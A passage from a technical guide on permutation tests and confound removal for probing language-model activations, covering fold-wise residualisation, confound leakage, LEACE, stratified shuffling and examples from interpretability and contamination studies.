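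(R − 1)/(N − R) × √(d_K d_L/2)

With effective dimensions of 20 and 4, that is 1.1 standard deviations, and the shortcut rejects roughly 30% of the time.

Evidence on CKA without confounds also indicates that effective dimension is what matters. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) gives a formal proposition relating CKA's chance level to effective dimension, and the averages over its shuffles matched the formula with a median error below 0.1% in every model family. It also reduced every model to 128 principal components and concluded that width didn't drive the trend it was studying. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* derives that, at a fixed sample size, greater width pushes CKA towards 1 whatever the true similarity. This is compatible with the first paper's findings if the extra dimensions vary independently, because effective dimension then grows with width.

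### A few very large dimensions

In many language models, a few activation dimensions take values far larger than the rest. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) requires a "massive" activation to be at least 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer, and notes that many are at least 10,000 times the median. They tend to occur in the vectors that researchers save, the hidden states passed from layer to layer. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) found the largest value there in 22 of 24 models, and the maximum grew with model size in most model families. Peak values also differ widely between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured peaks of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

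A large value is harmless if it is the same for every prompt, because the intercept removes it. Large values may often be nearly constant, since *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that the hidden state of a token with a massive activation hardly changes from one input to another. But *Model Internal Sleuthing* found that in the layers with very large activations, one or two principal components accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance, while models without such activations needed hundreds of components. A constant has no variance, so something in those layers does change between inputs. Saving only the last token of each prompt won't reliably avoid massive activations, because *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found them in every token's representation in the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Pythia models.

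If an outlier dimension does vary between prompts, its scale affects principal components, ridge regression and the kernel statistic, but not correlations or t-statistics for single dimensions. If one component holds 90% of the variance, the effective dimension is at most 1/0.9², or about 1.2. The shortcut's false positive rate then falls to about 7%, but the kernel test now tests only a single direction and will miss refusal-related activity in other directions. Dividing each residualised dimension by its standard deviation solves this.

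Rescaling a dimension doesn't make its distribution less heavy-tailed. Suppose a dimension is near 10 on 97 prompts and near 3,000 on the other three. Those three prompts are outliers in any units. Rotation gives an exact test if the noise is normal in at least one of the activations and the refusal score, but a yes/no score isn't normal, and neither are activations with such a dimension. Winkler and colleagues found too many false positives after rotation only when both tables had extremely heavy tails, but they did not simulate heavy tails in one table and yes/no data in the other.

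Outliers also reduce the test's power. If one prompt's activations are much larger than all the others, T is roughly that prompt's squared residual score. Ordinary shuffling gives that prompt each of the 100 residual scores about equally often, so the p-value can hardly fall below 0.01, however many shuffles the researcher runs.

The researcher can clip each dimension, for example at its 1st and 99th percentiles, or replace its values with their ranks across the prompts. Both can be done without the scores, so they don't bias the choice of test. The transformation should come before the confound regression, because clipping or ranking residuals makes them correlated with length again.

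Both methods turn a linear relationship between activations and confounds into a curved one. If an activation dimension rises linearly with length, its clipped version rises and then levels off, so a linear length column no longer removes all of length's effect. This does no harm if the scores are linear in length, because the regression then removes length's effect from the scores completely. If the scores also depend on length in a curved way, the curved parts left in the activations and the scores can correlate and produce a false positive. Adding a squared or logarithmic length column helps, but R then has one more column.

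Ranking also gives every dimension nearly the same variance, which usually raises the effective dimension. If d went from 1 to 30, the shortcut's false positive rate would go from 7% to 22%. A researcher who uses ranking to deal with outliers therefore has more need of a valid permutation scheme. The rotated test is still only approximate after ranking, because normally distributed activations don't guarantee normal noise around the confounds. When the activations have outliers and the scores are yes/no, simulating the false positive rate is safer than relying on the theory.

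### More confounds than prompts

A researcher may want to remove more than length and format, such as the topic of each prompt, its author, or a few hundred numbers describing its wording. Each independent confound column leaves one fewer row to test, so with 100 prompts, 90 columns leave only 10 rows and 100 columns leave none. With 90 columns, a valid test at the 5% level needs a partial correlation of about 0.60 to reject, compared with 0.21 for 16 columns. Residualise-then-shuffle would reject more than half the time even with no association.

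Hemerik and colleagues adapt Freedman–Lane to this situation by replacing least squares with ridge regression. For a penalty λ, the fitted scores are

H_λ Y = Z(Z′Z + λI)⁻¹Z′Y

and the residuals are (I − H_λ)Y, which are not zero even when the confounds outnumber the prompts. The researcher shuffles these residuals, adds them back to the fitted scores, applies I − H_λ again, and correlates the result with the activation dimension. Unlike in ordinary Freedman–Lane, adding back the fitted scores affects the result, because a second ridge fit removes them only in part. The researcher chooses λ once, by cross-validation on the real data, and keeps it for every shuffle. As a result, the method is fast enough for millions of shuffles.

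A second method, double residualisation, also subtracts a ridge fit of the confounds from the activation dimension. It then correlates the residuals with the reassembled scores, without applying I − H_λ to the scores again.

Hemerik and colleagues simulated both methods with 30 observations, one tested variable and up to 1,000 confounds, running 10,000 datasets per setting. They included a well-known competitor by Zhang and Zhang, which corrects the bias of a lasso fit and assumes that few confounds matter. These are the false positive rates at a nominal 5%. The Freedman–Lane column is for the version that leaves the tested variable as it is, which usually had more power than the version that residualises it:

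| Confounds | Setting | Ridge Freedman–Lane | Double residualisation | Zhang and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | All confounds matter slightly | 3.3% | 2.2% | 6.7% |
| 60 | Two matter; all highly correlated | 2.7% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| 60 | As above, very heavy-tailed errors | 3.1% | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| 60 | Two matter; uncorrelated, unequal error variance | 3.5% | 2.7% | 14.9% |
| 1,000 | Nine matter; moderately correlated | 0.7% | 1.5% | not run |
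| 1,000 | Nine matter; highly correlated | 3.2% | 3.6% | not run |

Both permutation methods kept their false positive rates below 5% throughout. The competitor did worse at stricter thresholds, rejecting 1.2% of the time at a nominal 0.1% in the first setting. An extension that tests 10 variables at once, with 490 confounds, had false positive rates between 1.7% and 3.3%.

Hemerik and colleagues acknowledge that the result for unequal error variance is surprising. The errors' standard deviation was proportional to the size of the tested variable, a pattern that gives ordinary Freedman–Lane a false positive rate of about 26% in large samples. With 60 confounds and 30 observations, a ridge fit probably leaves much of the confounds' contribution in the scores, and that contribution has constant variance. The methods are also generally conservative. A researcher with 100 prompts and 16 columns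 could not rely on either reason to keep false positives down.

The simulations used only normally distributed confounds with equal variances, which limits how well their results apply to activations. Ridge regression shrinks the confounds' coefficients, so some confounding remains, and a test with enough prompts will detect it. The only theoretical result assumes a fixed number of confounds and a growing sample, where the penalty becomes negligible and the methods behave like ordinary Freedman–Lane.

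Power is also poor unless the effect is large. When the tested coefficient was the same size as all the others, no method's detection rate was much higher than its false positive rate, so most of the power simulations used a tested coefficient much larger than the typical confound's. In real data with 71 samples and 4,088 genes, a shape much like that of a table of activations, no gene survived a Bonferroni correction under any method when each was tested with all the others as confounds.

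The R package phd, by Hemerik and colleagues, implements the two methods as `FLhd` and `doubleres`. By default, `FLhd` residualises both sides, so a researcher who wants the version in the table has to set `statistic="semipartialcor"`.

Barenholtz's study is an example of removing hundreds of confound columns with far more data. Earlier work had found that probes can read the location of places and the dates of historical figures from a language model's activations. Barenholtz asked how much of this comes from which words appear near each other in ordinary text. The baseline was static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. Barenholtz used ridge regression to predict the activations from the embeddings, which had 300 numbers per name, then subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on the remainder.

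The subtraction took out a third or less of the activations' variance but most of the probe's accuracy. For latitude and longitude, R² on unseen places fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39 in Llama-2-7B, and from 0.76 and 0.79 to between 0.20 and 0.29 in the smaller Pythia-2.8B. Two controls test whether the static embeddings were responsible:

- The variance-matched control removes random directions that hold the same share of the variance. It tests whether any removal of that size would have hurt the probe as much.
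- The shuffled control repeats the removal with each static vector assigned to the wrong name. It tests whether a regression on 300 columns would have done the damage regardless of their content.

Accuracy hardly changed under either control. The shuffled control matters more in smaller samples, because a least-squares regression on 300 unrelated columns removes about 300/(N − 1) of the variance by chance. That is around 1% with the roughly 27,000 places Barenholtz used for fitting, but 75% with 401 prompts.

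Neither control shows whether the remaining association is real, so the researcher still needs a valid test of it. The controls also don't show what the 300 columns contained. Barenholtz separately removed everything in the activations that was linearly predictable from a place's country, and R² fell to 0.01 or less. The accuracy that remained after controlling for the static embeddings therefore came mostly from information about the country, which the 300 columns had only partly captured.

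## Removing confounds from probes scored on held-out prompts

Most researchers train a probe on some of their prompts and score it on others, usually by cross-validation. They divide the prompts into, say, five folds, train on four, score on the fifth, and repeat until they have scored the probe on every fold. Having more dimensions than prompts no longer guarantees a perfect score, because the probe has to predict labels that weren't used to train it. But researchers also fit the confound correction to data, and held-out scoring adds choices about how to fit it.

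*Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI* lists three options for brain-imaging data: leave the data as they are, remove confounds from all the data at once, or remove them separately in each fold. Researchers can also leave the variable to predict as it is or correct it with coefficients from the training folds. In a permutation test, they must also choose whether to repeat the correction in every shuffle or hold it fixed.

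### Cleaning all the prompts at once

The simplest approach is to regress the activations on the confounds using all 100 prompts, and then cross-validate on the residuals. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tried this on brain scans of 122 women and 95 men. A linear classifier predicted each person's sex, and the confound was brain size, which had a correlation of about 0.65 with sex. After the correction, performance fell below chance, significantly so in some analyses, although they had expected it only to drop towards chance.

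Removing a confound can make a classifier do worse than guessing. Suppose, as an extreme case, that prompt format completely determines refusal. Removing format then gives refusals and other answers the same average on every activation dimension across the training and held-out prompts combined. If refusals average slightly higher than other answers on one dimension in the training prompts, they must average slightly lower in the held-out prompts for the overall averages to match. A probe that learns the training pattern therefore gets the held-out prompts wrong.

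Weaker confounds have the same effect, but smaller. As in any test that removes confounds from one side only, the correlations between cleaned activations and raw labels vary too little. When a confound explains about 42% of the variance in the labels, as brain size did here, the correlations spread only three-quarters as widely as they would by chance. In simulations, Snoek and colleagues showed that accuracy tends to drop below chance when this spread is too narrow, and that the problem grows with the number of features and the strength of the confound.

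Removing the confound from the labels as well, again using all prompts at once, raises the held-out score instead of lowering it. If a format has only two prompts, their activation residuals are a and −a, and their label residuals are c and −c. A probe that learns from the first prompt that a goes with c will correctly predict −c for the second, even if the activations and labels are unrelated. The effect is weaker in larger samples, but among prompts with similar confound values, the activation residuals are still linked to each other in the same way as the label residuals.

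Held-out scoring therefore doesn't protect residualise-then-shuffle from excess false positives. For a simple similarity-based probe with 100 prompts, 16 confound columns and an effective dimension of 30, an approximate derivation gives a false-positive rate of roughly 20% at a nominal 5%, about the same as without cross-validation. Refitting the confounds after each shuffle gives the shuffled scores the same upward bias, so the p-value can still be valid, but the score itself would still be too high to estimate accuracy on new prompts.

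### Fitting the correction on the training prompts

Snoek and colleagues recommend fold-wise removal. In each fold, the researcher fits the confound regression to the training prompts only, then uses the same coefficients to clean both sets:

B = Z⁺(train) X(train)

X(train, clean) = X(train) − Z(train) B

X(test, clean) = X(test) − Z(test) B

The held-out activations no longer influence the correction, so the training and held-out patterns are not forced to cancel. The below-chance scores disappeared in both the brain data and the simulations. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* compared the two approaches for predicting sex from resting brain activity, with brain size and age as confounds, and found that fold-wise removal gave estimates closer to performance on new data. The method also suits length confounds. *Family lexicon*, a study relating language models to brain activity,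 used it to remove the length of people's and places' names.

Fold-wise removal is less thorough in small samples. With 80 training prompts and 16 confound columns, errors in the fitted coefficients add a confound-related component to each held-out activation dimension. If the confounds are roughly normal, this component has about a quarter as much variance as the dimension's own noise. It is as likely to hurt a linear probe as to help it, so the average score stays at chance. But if the labels depend on the confounds, the scores vary more between datasets than they do across shuffles of the raw labels.

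Snoek and colleagues also tested discarding people until brain size and sex were no longer significantly correlated. This made performance look too good, because the procedure tended to discard the people who were hardest to classify.

### Leakage to non-linear probes

Fold-wise removal works for linear classifiers, but Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) found in *Confound-leakage* that it can make the confound available to a non-linear one. They began with the strongest possible confound, the label itself. In their first example, the task was to predict whether a bank's customers would take out a term deposit. A small decision tree, which classifies by a series of thresholds, had an AUC of 0.75 on held-out customers. After they regressed the label out of every feature, the AUC rose to 0.98, although the cleaned features had a median correlation of 0.99 with the originals. They repeated the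 test with shuffled features, which contained no information about the customers, and the AUC was 0.52 without the correction and 0.98 with it.

Removing a confound can add information about it to a yes/no feature. Suppose a feature is active on 50% of prompts in format A and 52% in format B. Removing format means subtracting 0.50 from the values in format A and 0.52 from those in format B. The values become 0.50 and −0.50 in format A, and 0.48 and −0.52 in format B, so each value now identifies the format. If format predicts refusal, a decision tree can use these small differences to predict refusal too.

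Hamdan and colleagues found that rounding has the same effect. When they predicted a random number from an unrelated feature rounded to one digit, regressing out the target raised R² from −0.08 to 0.70. Without rounding, the prediction stayed at chance. Skewed features also leaked information about the target. A random forest (a combination of many decision trees) reached an R² of 0.23 with skewed features, compared with −0.04 with normally distributed ones.

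Activations could be vulnerable for similar reasons, since researchers often save them in 16-bit formats that round each value. The problem is clearer for sparse features, which are exactly zero on most prompts. Wherever a feature is zero, its residual is the negative of the value predicted from length, so it reveals the length directly.

Using the label as the confound is deliberately extreme, because the researcher needs the held-out labels to remove it from the held-out data. Across ten public datasets, doing this improved the performance of decision trees on eight, random forests and small neural networks on seven, and a non-linear support vector machine on five. With simulated confounds correlated with the label at 0.2 to 0.8, Hamdan and colleagues saw possible leakage in five of the ten datasets.

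They also found this effect in a realistic medical problem. A random forest used 6,016 speech features to distinguish people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder from controls in a sample of 126. Removing age, sex, education and a depression score from the features raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. Removing only the depression score raised it to 0.91, and the AUC was still 0.84 when they shuffled the features before removing the score. Most of the apparent accuracy could therefore have come from the depression information they were trying to exclude.

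The errors in the two studies are in opposite directions because subtracting a linear fit both removes the linear association with the confound and shifts each prompt's activations by an amount that depends on its confound value. A linear probe responds mainly to the removal of the association. If the fit covers all the prompts, less association remains than chance would leave, and the score falls below chance. A non-linear probe can detect the shifts, which raises its score. Fitting by fold doesn't prevent this, because the same formula shifts the held-out prompts.

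| Correction fitted on | What the researcher cleans | Probe | Held-out score with no real association |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | Activations | Linear | Below chance if the confounds predict the labels well |
| All prompts | Activations and labels | Linear | Above chance |
| Training folds | Either or both | Linear | At chance on average |
| Training folds | Activations | Non-linear | Can be far above chance |

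A score that rises after confound removal is a warning sign of leakage, but not proof, because removing a confound can also raise the score by removing noise. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports slightly better predictions after removing sex, age and education, and attributes the improvement to leakage, but the differences are so small that this cause is hard to establish.

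Hamdan and colleagues suggest shuffling the features before the correction, as they did with the bank data. If the score is still above chance, the correction is leaking. A chance-level score is less informative because the test can miss leakage. In one of their simulations, removing the confound raised R² from 0.29 to 0.42 through leakage alone, yet the shuffled features gave −0.01. They know of no procedure that can rule out leakage, so a linear probe is the safer choice after regressing out confounds.

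### Keeping labels and folds intact

For a graded score, such as a sycophancy rating from 1 to 10, the researcher can remove the confounds from both the activations and the scores fold by fold, then train a ridge regression to predict the residual score. The Freedman–Lane test also works here. Each shuffle produces a new set of artificial scores, and the researcher reruns the whole cross-validation on them, including the confound regressions and any tuning.

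Yes/no labels are harder to handle because residualising turns them into numbers such as 0.63 or −0.12. There are then no longer two classes to separate, so balanced accuracy and AUC don't apply.

Row rotation has the same problem, and it also mixes prompts together. In the example with four prompts of lengths 1 to 4, suppose the model answers the shortest and refuses the rest, so the labels are 0, 1, 1, 1. The rotated labels are −0.5 and −0.22, which don't correspond to either class. Because of the mixing, a held-out row contains parts of prompts that are also in the training rows. After rotating all the prompts together, a researcher can't hold out an entire topic or train on one subject area and test on another. Rotation can still work for a ridge regression on graded scores if the noise is close to normal, but its folds divide up mixtures of prompts.

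A researcher with yes/no labels can shuffle the activations instead, following Smith's scheme for ordinary regression:

1. Run the probe on the real data with fold-wise confound removal, and record the held-out AUC.
2. Regress the activations on the confounds using all prompts, and keep the residuals.
3. Shuffle the rows of residuals, keeping each row of 8,192 numbers together.
4. Rerun everything from step 1 on the shuffled rows with the real labels, including the fold-wise removal and the tuning.
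5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and compute the p-value as before.

The labels remain binary and stay attached to their own prompts, confounds and folds. Adding the fitted values back is unnecessary because the fold-wise regression would remove them exactly. Each shuffle also produces different errors in the fold-wise coefficients, so the shuffled scores include the extra variation that a raw-label shuffle misses. Smith's scheme performed well in simulations with a single tested variable, but none of the studies above tested it with cross-validated probes, so researchers should first check its false positive rate on simulated labels. For a non-linear probe, it may also miss leakage from rounding or exact zeros, because the residuals no longer contain either. Shuffling labels only among prompts of similar length is another way to keep them binary.

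Holding the correction fixed across shuffles saves computing time. This is harmless when the correction is applied to the activations and only the labels are shuffled, because that regression never uses the labels. Any step that does use the labels, such as choosing the penalty in Jalal-Kamali's probe, has to be repeated in every shuffle.

### Removing a length direction

Instead of regressing activations on length, some researchers find a "length direction" in the activations and project it out. Both are sometimes called residualising, but they remove different things. Regression subtracts an amount that depends on the prompt's actual length. Projection subtracts whatever the activations contain along one direction v of length 1:

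x(clean) = x − (x · v) v

This erases everything along v, including any information about refusal. It may also fail to remove length, depending on how the researcher chooses v. An obvious choice is the weights of a probe that predicts length from the activations, but a two-dimensional example shows why these are the wrong weights to remove. Let L be length and n be unrelated noise, both with mean zero and variance 1, and let the two activation dimensions be

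x₁ = L + n and x₂ = n

The best predictor of length is x₁ − x₂, which equals L, so the probe's weights are (1, −1). Projecting them out leaves (x₁ + x₂)/2 in both dimensions. This equals (L + 2n)/2, which has a correlation of 1/√5 (about 0.45) with length. The probe used x₂ only to cancel the noise in x₁, so removing its weights leaves length and noise mixed together.

The direction to remove is the one along which activations change with length. Write c for the list of covariances between length and each dimension, which is (1, 0) here. Projecting out c leaves (0, n), which is uncorrelated with length. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), a method for removing a concept from activations, uses both c and the probe's weights w:

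x(clean) = x − c (w · x)/(w · c)

This version applies to a single numerical concept, with x measured from its average. After cleaning, the covariance between the activations and length is c − c(w · c)/(w · c) = 0, so no linear probe can predict length better than a constant on the data used for the fit. In the example, LEACE gives (n, n) and changes the activations less than projecting out c does, with an average squared change of 1 instead of 2.

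With 8,192 dimensions and 80 training prompts, the activations will almost certainly predict length perfectly on the training prompts, so LEACE gives the same result there as regressing on length. On held-out prompts, LEACE subtracts the length predicted from the activations, which may be far from the real length. Ordinary fold-wise regression is therefore the better choice for a linear probe and a known confound such as prompt length. LEACE has an advantage with non-linear probes because its correction on held-out prompts depends only on their activations, so it can't add information about length that they didn't already contain. Like regression, LEACE doesn't remove non-linear traces of length, and a researcher still has to fit it on the training folds.

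Pradhan and Goley used projection in their study of sound and misapplied statistical methodology. They regressed prompt length on the layer 8 activations of OLMo 3.1 32B and projected out the direction given by the regression weights. The average AUC over six pairs of training and test areas fell from 0.92 to 0.79, and individual pairs ended up between 0.72 and 0.91. Projecting out the regression weights may leave the activations correlated with length, so some of the 0.79 could still come from length.

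Other results in the same study are better evidence that the probe used more than length. Within the venture capital prompts, length alone separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.485, which is no better than chance, but probes trained on marketing or public health reached about 0.83 on those prompts without any correction.

The study's permutation test doesn't settle the matter, because it covers only the length-only predictor. Pradhan and Goley report no permutation test for the 0.79.

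A suitable test would also have very few possible label arrangements. Within a subject area, the prompts in each class share essentially the same description of the method, so almost any difference in wording will separate the classes, in one direction or the other. The density of technical jargon, for example, had a transfer AUC of exactly 0 for three of the six pairs and 1 for a fourth. If the wording is the unit that a test should shuffle, three subject areas allow eight label assignments. Swapping the labels in all three areas leaves every AUC unchanged, so only four assignments are distinct and the smallest possible p-value is 1/4. Adding subject areas would lower this minimum, but adding more prompts with the same wording would not.

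Pradhan and Goley fitted a second correction for jargon density, this time on the training area only. Average AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.89 in OLMo and rose from 0.83 to 0.93 in Qwen 32B. They attribute the rise to removing noise that differed between subject areas. But density separated the two classes perfectly within venture capital and within public health, so a correction that removed all linear information about density there would also have removed most of the difference between the classes. The high scores suggest that much of the density-related variation remained.

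### A correction more variable than its null distribution

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) gives a detailed example of what happens when a permutation test treats an estimated correction as known. Braun looked for benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. He trained linear probes to distinguish suspect questions from reference questions that the model had probably not seen. A successful probe might be detecting familiarity, or just differences in topic and style.

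To account for those differences, a researcher could train a second classifier on surface features of the text and subtract its accuracy from the probe's. Braun simulated this with 200 suspect questions, twice as many reference questions, and surface differences but no contamination. At a nominal 5% level, taking the largest excess over the layers as the statistic, the false positive rate depended on the number of surface features:

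| Surface features in the control | Accuracy of the control | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65.2% | 3.0% |
| 400 | 60.9% | 53.0% |
| 1,200 | 57.0% | 98.8% |

Adding features made the control worse at predicting held-out questions, because it had to estimate more coefficients from the same data. This increased the probe's excess over the control. The permutation test can't correct for this, because with shuffled labels neither classifier predicts better than chance, however many coefficients it has. A researcher who added surface features to be thorough would have found contamination almost every time.

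Braun's solution tests how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, using weights that add up to zero. The control's accuracy is the same for every layer, so it cancels out. The false positive rate was at most 2.5% for all three sizes. But surface differences can also become easier or harder to read in later layers. When they became 50% stronger with depth, the test rejected the null hypothesis 72% of the time.

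As a second correction, Braun split the reference questions into two groups that differed on a surface feature, trained probes to tell the groups apart, and subtracted the resulting layer-by-layer profile. Since neither group contained suspect questions, the profile should reflect only surface differences. The false positive rate fell to 5%. The two comparisons also needed equal sample sizes, because in one simulation a baseline from half as many questions raised the false positive rate from 6.7% to 21.7%.

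Refitting the probe for every label shuffle also kept the false positive rate lower, at 2.0% to 2.5%, compared with up to 8.7% when resampling the questions with the trained probe kept fixed. Refitting took little extra time because, with a fixed penalty, a ridge probe's held-out predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels. With 1,000 questions per set, 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds using this matrix, compared with an estimated 1.9 hours for retraining.

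Braun then applied the method to a real model with 1.4 billion parameters. Other researchers had inserted a random part of a benchmark into the model's training data, repeating the questions 7 or 50 times. Random selection made the inserted and withheld questions comparable, and surface features separated them no better than chance. Braun ran four tests, one for each repetition count at each of two text lengths, and one was significant (p = 0.0075).

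However, the shuffles had held the subtracted profile fixed, even though it depended on a random split of the reference questions. When Braun recomputed the profile with eight random seeds per test, its contribution to the statistic had a standard deviation 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the permutation null. The simulations had missed this variation because they split the questions on a feature closely tied to the real surface differences. In real text, the feature tracked those differences poorly, so the split was nearly arbitrary.

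Braun added random noise with the measured variance to each shuffled statistic, and the p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745. A quick calculation gives about the same p-value. A one-sided p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to 2.43 standard deviations. In this test, the noise's standard deviation was 1.31 times that of the shuffled statistics, so the combined standard deviation is √(1 + 1.31²), or 1.65 times the original. That puts the result 1.47 standard deviations from zero, for a p-value of about 0.07.

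The original finding was doubtful for other reasons too. It came from the model that had seen the questions 7 times, while neither test on the model that had seen them 50 times was significant. Using a shorter part of the same questions also reversed the sign of the result. The corrected p-value is approximate because it assumes that the added error is normal and independent of the shuffles, and because eight seeds give only a rough estimate of that error's size.

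Braun's correction subtracted a baseline instead of regressing out confounds, but the same rule applies to both methods. If the correction would change with a different random split or a different sample, the null distribution has to include that variation. Freedman–Lane does this for confound coefficients by re-estimating them after every shuffle. For a baseline like Braun's, the researcher could draw a new split in each shuffle, or average over many splits to reduce the variation that comes from the choice of split.

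## Limiting which prompts may be swapped

The methods so far estimate what the confounds contribute and subtract it. A researcher can instead leave the data unchanged and swap refusal scores only between prompts of the same length and format. If the activations are unrelated to refusal among such prompts, either score could just as easily have come from either prompt, so the swap is fair. Restricting swaps also helps when observations depend on each other, as tokens from the same prompt do.

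### Shuffling within length bins

A stratified shuffle has five steps:

1. Sort the prompts into bins by length, without looking at the behaviour scores.
2. Compute the statistic on all the prompts together.
3. Shuffle the scores separately within each bin.
4. Recompute the statistic, including any tuning that uses the scores.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and compute the p-value as before.

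Suppose the researcher sorts 100 prompts into ten bins of ten, from shortest to longest, and tests one activation dimension. In this invented example, refusals and the activation both rise with length:

| Bin | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Average activation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

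Suppose the statistic, the total activation over the 40 prompts that the model refused, is 310. An unrestricted shuffle assigns the 40 refusal labels to prompts at random, so the total averages 40 × 5.5 = 220. If activations within a bin have a standard deviation of 1, the shuffled totals have a standard deviation of about 15, and the real total is six standard deviations above their average.

A stratified shuffle keeps the number of refusals in each bin fixed. The total then averages 0 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + … + 10 × 10 = 307, with a standard deviation of about 3.8. The real total is only 0.8 standard deviations above that average, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.2. Length explains nearly all of the association. The shortest and longest bins don't affect the result, because every prompt in them has the same score.

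A stratified shuffle does not require the effect of length to be linear. Suppose refusals and the activation are both high for very short and very long prompts, and this U-shape explains 30% of the variance of each. If the lengths are spread evenly around the middle, regressing on a linear length column removes none of the U-shape. The residuals then have a correlation of 0.3, which gives a p-value of about 0.003 with 100 prompts. A stratified shuffle preserves the U-shape in every shuffled dataset, except for the variation within each bin.

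When a confound has only a few values, as format does, shuffling scores within each value gives an exact test as long as those scores are exchangeable and unrelated to the activations. If format is the only confound, residualise-then-shuffle no longer inflates false positives, because shuffling within formats doesn't reintroduce differences between them. Unequal variance between formats is also harmless, because the noisier scores stay in their own format. In the earlier example with refusal rates of 2% and 50%, Freedman–Lane rejected about 11% of the time, and shuffling within formats lowers this to 5%.

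The method suits probes because the labels stay yes/no and the activations can have any number of dimensions. The probe's accuracy includes whatever it gets from length on both the real and the shuffled data, so the p-value is fair. The gap to report is between the real accuracy and the average shuffled accuracy, because the gap between the real accuracy and 0.5 includes the contribution from length.

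### How many bins

Prompts in the same bin still differ in length. If lengths are spread evenly and the researcher cuts them into K equally wide bins, 1/K² of the variance in length remains inside the bins. That is 4% for five bins and 1% for ten. Whether this matters depends on the number of prompts. The table gives approximate false positive rates at a nominal 5%, derived for an activation and a score that each have a correlation of 0.7 with length and are otherwise unrelated:

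| Bins | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 7% | 21% | 96% |
| 10 | 5% | 6% | 16% |
| 20 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Residualise-then-shuffle improves as prompts are added, but a stratified shuffle with a fixed number of bins gets worse, because the test becomes more sensitive to the small amount of confounding left within the bins. Larger samples therefore need more bins. Real prompt lengths are also skewed, so if ten bins hold equal numbers of prompts, the last might run from 2,000 to 20,000 tokens and contain most of the remaining confounding.

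Narrower bins reduce power because they limit how shuffling can vary the scores. With 100 prompts, an unrestricted shuffle can vary the scores along 99 dimensions, compared with 90 for ten bins and 50 for 50 pairs. If an unrestricted test would detect an association 80% of the time in data without confounding, restricting the swaps would lower that to about 76% with ten bins, 71% with 20 and 51% with pairs. Ten bins are a reasonable choice for 100 prompts.

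Limiting swaps is harder with several confounds at once. The 16 columns in the running example could be an intercept, prompt length and 14 indicators that distinguish 15 formats. Ten length bins in each of 15 formats make 150 cells for 100 prompts, so many prompts would have no other prompt to swap with. A workable compromise is to run Freedman–Lane on length and format but shuffle its residuals only within formats. The regression adjusts for length, including its effect within each format, and the restricted shuffle accounts for unequal variance between formats.

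### What recent studies found

Most of a study's results can depend on the choice of shuffle. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether two content guards (classifiers that screen prompts for unsafe requests) internally represent harmful content in encoded text. They trained a probe on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts in plain text, applied it to the encoded versions, and took the best AUC over 32 layers and two token positions. The harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and the benign ones 74, and length alone separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.65.

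To build the null distribution, Zhang and colleagues kept the probe fixed and shuffled the harmful and benign labels within ten bins of character length. They repeated this 200 times, each time taking the best AUC over the same 64 combinations. With an unrestricted shuffle, the probe was significant for 17 of 19 encodings in one guard and 12 in the other. Shuffling within length bins reduced these counts to 6 and 7.

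Separate evidence suggests that the lost results were mostly false positives. At least 10 of the 17 and 7 of the 12 involved encodings that the guard's underlying language model could not decode at all when asked. After stratification, only 1 and 3 results involving such encodings remained.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the test with 5 and 20 bins. In one guard, the three doubtful results were the only ones that changed with the number of bins. In the other, the doubtful result was significant every time. Trying several bin counts is an easy way to check for leftover length effects, but it can't detect other confounds.

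*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines when, during training, a model's output weights for individual words begin to reflect 35 categories of meaning, such as animals. Its permutation test was stratified, shuffling category labels only among tokens with similar frequency, length, weight norm, spacing and type of character. With 20 shuffles per category, the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048. A category could reach the 5% level only by beating all 20 shuffles, and none could have remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for 35 tests, which needs at least 699 shuffles per category.

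He and colleagues treat these shuffles as a check on confounds. For that purpose, the size of the gap is more useful than the p-value. Median probe accuracy was near the shuffled values before training and ended 0.27 above the median cutoff.

Even exact matching on length may not be enough. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision models given pictures of written words represent nouns from the same category similarly. The category labels were shuffled within three groups of word length. The result was still significant (p = 0.039) for an untrained network, which can't have learned what any word means. In that network, an average of 18.3% of a noun's ten nearest neighbours shared its category, compared with 16.4% by chance.

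Gjølbye and colleagues also compared similarities between words in the vision models with those in text and speech models, this time shuffling only among words of equal length. The untrained network scored higher than all 1,000 shuffles in every comparison, probably because words of equal length still differ in their letters. They therefore judged the trained models against the untrained one. The largest trained model scored 30.8% on the noun test, far more than visual form seems able to explain.

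### Confounds without natural bins

With bins, two prompts are either fully interchangeable or not interchangeable. *The Conditional Permutation Test for Independence While Controlling for Confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a test that allows every swap but gives a lower probability to swaps with less plausible results.

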